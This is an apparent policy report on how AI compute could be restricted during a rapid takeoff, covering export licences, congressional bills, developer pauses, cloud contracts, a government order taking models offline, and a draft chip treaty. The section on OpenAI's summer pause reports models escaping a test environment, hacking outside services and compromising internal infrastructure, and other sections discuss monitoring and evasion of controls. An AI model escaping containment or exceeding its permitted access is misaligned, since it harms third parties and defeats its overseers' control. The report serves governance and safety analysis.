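The approvals are spread over several large companies. EconoTimes lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, plus 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Smaller approvals include 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. ByteDance's total of 150,000 chips is large for a Chinese developer, but in H100e it is only about a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

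We can't tell from these figures how many chips reached China. The tables list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. Nvidia told PBS News in November that it had made "limited shipments" under the licences and had since stopped. Nvidia's decision doesn't bind AMD, which had approval for at least 300,000 of the chips.

If all the approved chips had been in China at the end of 2025, China's stock would have risen from 2 million to about 2.9 million H100e, and the American advantage would have fallen from 7 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Approving all 3.4 million would have brought it below 3 to 1. One year's licensing decisions could therefore have changed the ratio more than all the smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate. But delivering and installing the chips would still have taken months, so the decisions would have had little effect on a takeoff already under way.

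### The bills before Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. Many in Congress disagree. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three bills on chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

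His approval was the last the bills needed before joining the package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But as of 4 December they were not law, and the final text could still change.

| Bill | Main provisions | Timing |
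|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern; also targets remote access | At least 18 months; Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Commerce would have up to one year to impose the requirement |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron | Allied countries would have 150 days to align their controls |

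The AI Overwatch Act would have a limited effect on current chip sales, because current policy allows case-by-case sales of the older H200 but not of Blackwell chips. The act would mainly stop an administration from relaxing that policy. If it became law this month, its ban would last until at least June 2028. That would cover all of a one-year takeoff that began in early 2027, but only the first half of a three-year one.

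The Chip Security Act could reduce smuggling, but slowly. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of security check, including a "periodic" inspection. Rehman considers this inspection too weak because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is reasonable. A bigger limitation for a takeoff is that the requirement applies to chips when someone exports or transfers them, so most of the 660,000 H100e already in China would keep working without a tracking device.

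Nvidia may act before the law requires it to. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced it would make specialist cloud companies outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. The software could help investigators find diverted chips at companies that still want Nvidia's business, but smugglers have little reason to install it.

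The MATCH Act's limits on equipment sales would take longest to affect AI. If new controls took about as long as Grunewald expected in 2025, a law passed this month would start to affect Chinese models in about 2031 or 2032. Limits on servicing could work faster, because factories need parts and maintenance for machines they already own. But negotiators have weakened that provision. According to Faisal, ASML and other suppliers would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so. How quickly the limits worked would depend on how often officials refused permission.

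## Limiting the use of chips already installed

A rule limiting the use of installed chips can take effect without manufacturing or shipping delays, because complying only requires stopping a program. How soon the program stops depends on who gives the order and whether anyone has to obey it.

| Who acts | Legal basis | Time to effect | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer pauses its own work | Control of its own systems; company policy | Hours to days | Chips move to other models; rivals carry on |
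| A cloud provider refuses or reassigns chips | The rental contract | Three months or more, unless the provider breaks the contract | The developer rents elsewhere; the next tenant does similar research |
| A government orders a model offline | In June 2026, American export law, on disputed grounds | Hours | Other models do the same work; use inside the company continues |
| Several governments gather chips at monitored sites | A treaty and national laws | About four months after the treaty starts, in one draft | Missing chips; undeclared sites |

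Cutting a data centre's power and disabling chips remotely would be further options.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, then restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

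OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that staff reviewed other research workloads one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, five and a half weeks after the shutdown, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

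OpenAI chose to do this. It later restricted Astra, a model it was preparing to release, under its Preparedness Framework. The company wrote these rules on dangerous capabilities and can revise them.

A developer can act faster than any outsider because it controls the software on its chips. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

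Monitoring also uses compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. In the running example, where OpenAI devotes 104,000 H100e to automated researchers, about 17,000 would go to monitoring, leaving 87,000 for the researchers.

Rivals do not have to join a pause. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But when OpenAI paused alone, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

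### Where Astra's chips went

The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, because teams had to rebuild their workflows before they could continue. A narrower restriction in August had almost no effect on the total.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

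For a 17.2% rise to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. Astra's initial share was therefore about a quarter, and it fell to about a tenth. The total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use with Astra, and says colleagues gave similar accounts. It expects the same to happen whenever a developer introduces new controls, because the chips are still valuable. In a takeoff, a ban on using the best model for research would therefore leave about as many automated researchers at work, but they would run on the second-best model. If that model is only a few months older, the ban would set the research workforce back by a few months of progress.

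The figures cover one week at OpenAI, and only the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed. They leave out other kinds of training and the chips that serve customers, so they can't show whether chips sat idle after the July shutdown or moved to other work. The fall in Astra's allocation is also hard to interpret, because most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August went on testing the new safeguards, and some of those tests may have finished.

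Chip counts also don't measure how much research was lost. Researchers may have moved to projects that mattered much less to them, in which case the 2% understates how much the restriction slowed progress. OpenAI also had other strong models to fall back on, so a developer whose best model was far ahead of its others would lose more.

### SpaceX's chips and Anthropic's contract

A cloud provider can restrict developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but has much less power over Google or Meta.

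Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how quickly installed chips can change users. In early May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts, within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a slightly slower schedule, in which capacity would build up during May and June at a reduced fee. Anthropic would then pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

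Two months is a third of the six-month lag assumed earlier for a halt to chip production. But this transfer was easy. In a post that Willison also quotes, Elon Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. A provider would need longer if it first had to move out a tenant that had its own customers.

Taking the chips back is slower. The original prospectus allowed either side to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX then amended it so that the 90-day option began only after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, which makes about six months in total. Under the later terms in Anthropic's prospectus, the first of the initial periods ends in January 2027, so SpaceX couldn't recover any chips through the notice clause before about April. A three-month takeoff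 that began this month would be over by then.

SpaceX had commercial reasons for wanting a short contract. Musk said the company might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight", as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports. He also claimed a right to reclaim them if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The formal press release omitted this condition, according to Fortune (2026). If the contract also omits it, SpaceX could still cut Anthropic off at once, but it would lose $1.25 billion a month and risk being sued for breach of contract.

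Whatever the reason, the chips would probably keep running, because SpaceX could give them to SpaceXAI or rent them to another developer. OpenAI saw the same substitution between its models, but here the work would move between companies. Signs of this would be a data centre whose power use doesn't fall and a developer that starts using another provider.

A refusal would be more effective if several providers joined in. Since five companies own 71% of the world's capacity, few would have to agree. But these companies have money at stake in the developers they would be refusing. Amazon, for example, is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main providers.

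### Two Anthropic models go offline

A government can act within hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

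The US government believed that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had been shown found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which makes one company apply for a licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and it is doubtful that the law allows it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. A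 lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection.

About two weeks after the order, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that access to both models began to return on 1 July. The episode lasted 19 days. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Commerce set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal.

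The order left the chips running, since Commerce put no limit on Anthropic's computing and all of the company's other models stayed online. It is unclear how Anthropic used the freed capacity because it hasn't published figures like OpenAI's, but customers had an obvious reason to switch to its older models.

A more basic problem in a takeoff is that export law deals with transfers to foreign people and places. American staff could in principle have kept using both models inside the company, and an automated researcher on Anthropic's own servers has no nationality. An order to stop internal research would probably need a different legal basis. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block the deployment of dangerous models. If deployment means release to customers, that power might not cover internal use either.

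Failure would also be harder to detect inside a company, because outsiders can't see what a developer runs for its own staff, whereas anyone can check whether a public model still answers questions.

### Capping models or capping chips

A cap on total computing would prevent the substitution that happened at OpenAI. If the company had been required to switch off the chips it took from Astra, its computing for the analysed workloads would have fallen by about 15% instead of 2%.

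But a developer under a cap can choose what to cut, and would presumably protect its most valuable work. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, a leading developer uses 20% of its chips to serve customers, 14% for experiments and 6% for automated researchers. If a government switched off a fifth of the developer's chips, research might not slow at all, because the developer could take the whole cut from the chips that serve customers. In theory, it could lose 80% of its chips before it had to reduce either experiments or automated researchers. The losses would harm it well before that point, because it also needs revenue and new training runs.

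Better software also makes a cap less effective over time. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles in seven or eight months. At six times that pace, it doubles in five or six weeks. A developer that lost half its chips could then run as many automated researchers as before fairly soon. Large experiments would take longer to recover if they still needed the same number of chips.

A cap is easier to enforce in one respect, because an inspector can confirm that a chip is switched off without reading any code. To find out which model a running chip is serving, the inspector has to get access to the developer's software or trust the developer's records.

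The right limit depends on the danger. Astra's hacking skills were a reason to restrict that model, and it mattered little that the chips went to weaker ones. If the worry is the overall speed of research, a government would have to cap chip use tightly enough to slow research, or combine a looser cap with rules on what the remaining chips may be used for.

### A treaty on existing chips

A cap in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so some researchers have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

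A later draft goes into much more detail about chips that already exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans until someone knows how to make it safe. Their main provisions on chips are:

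- Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country finds every cluster with more than 16 H100e of capacity and moves it to a declared site, or declares the site where it already is.
- Each country registers the location, type and number of these chips, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Anyone who wants to move AI chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval.
- Inspectors visit the sites and check what the chips are doing.

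Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. If the American government needed to seize chips, it could take them for public use, but the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. Congress would probably have to pass a law to implement the treaty, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, working together, would reach the upper limit in about ten minutes. The ban would therefore rule out nearly all frontier training on today's chips.

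Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. They answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. That is right for a software-driven takeoff, since the chips that could run one today could still run one in 2028. Scher and colleagues also want to track new production, so that no unmonitored stock builds up.

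By far the longest delay would come before the 120 days began. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. Scher and colleagues still say, in the version published in July 2026, that there is no political will for their treaty.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is also meant to take effect before AI can do AI research. It mainly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models. If one of those models could already do most of the research, an inspector might confirm that a data centre was only running an old model, as the rules allow, while that model was doing the work of many researchers. The draft does prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but it enforces this through interviews and whistleblowers, which are suited to human researchers. Scher and colleagues accept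 that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures.

### Hidden chips, small clusters and rival states

Governments will hesitate to sign an agreement unless they can check whether others are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says an agreement's political feasibility can depend on this.

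Large sites are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100e is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. National authorities would have to use sales records, reporting laws and interviews with technicians to find the smaller sites. This works only if the government wants to find them, because a state that was hiding chips could sabotage its own search.

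A hidden site with 10,000 H100e could run about 800 to 1,400 of today's agents if it did nothing else, roughly a tenth as many as 6% of OpenAI's chips could have run at the end of 2025. One such site would be a poor base for a takeoff, but ten or twenty together would not be. Epoch AI estimates that China has 660,000 smuggled H100e, enough to fill 66 such sites. Sales records may not help much in finding smuggled chips.

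A cluster of 16 H100e would take about a thousand years to match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the largest known in 2025, so setting the limit there can seem needlessly strict. Such a cluster could run only one or two of today's agents, and keeping the 104,000 H100e in the OpenAI example below the limit would mean splitting them into 6,500 clusters. The draft also forbids networking small clusters together or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

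Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because of software progress. If training efficiency triples each year, the limit has to fall by the same factor to stay equally strict, which is their main reason for restricting research too. In a takeoff at six times the recent pace, efficiency would improve 729-fold in a year, and 16 H100e could then do the work of nearly 12,000 today. If small training runs gain only 1.5-fold a year at the recent pace, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the 16 could do the work of about 180. Even then, a treaty that came into force during a takeoff would need new limits every few months.

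Gathering the chips in stages could also be faster. One alternative in the draft gives countries 10 days to declare every site above 100,000 H100e, such as Colossus 1, and centralise its chips, then another 30 days to do the same for sites above 10,000. Scher and colleagues warn that staging would also give states more time to hide their smaller clusters.

Countries that don't sign an agreement could also undermine it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. In a reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere.

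About 82% of capacity is in the United States and China, which gives that reply some support. But the chips elsewhere had twice the capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If a coalition of the United States and China refused to send more chips to other countries, that would do little to stop a fast takeoff on the chips already there. The coalition would have to include the countries with the largest data centres from the start, or persuade the companies that own them.

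A member could also leave the treaty and restart frontier training quickly, because the treaty preserves the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They rely on gathering the chips in known places, which would make it easier for other countries to notice a breakout and disable the sites.
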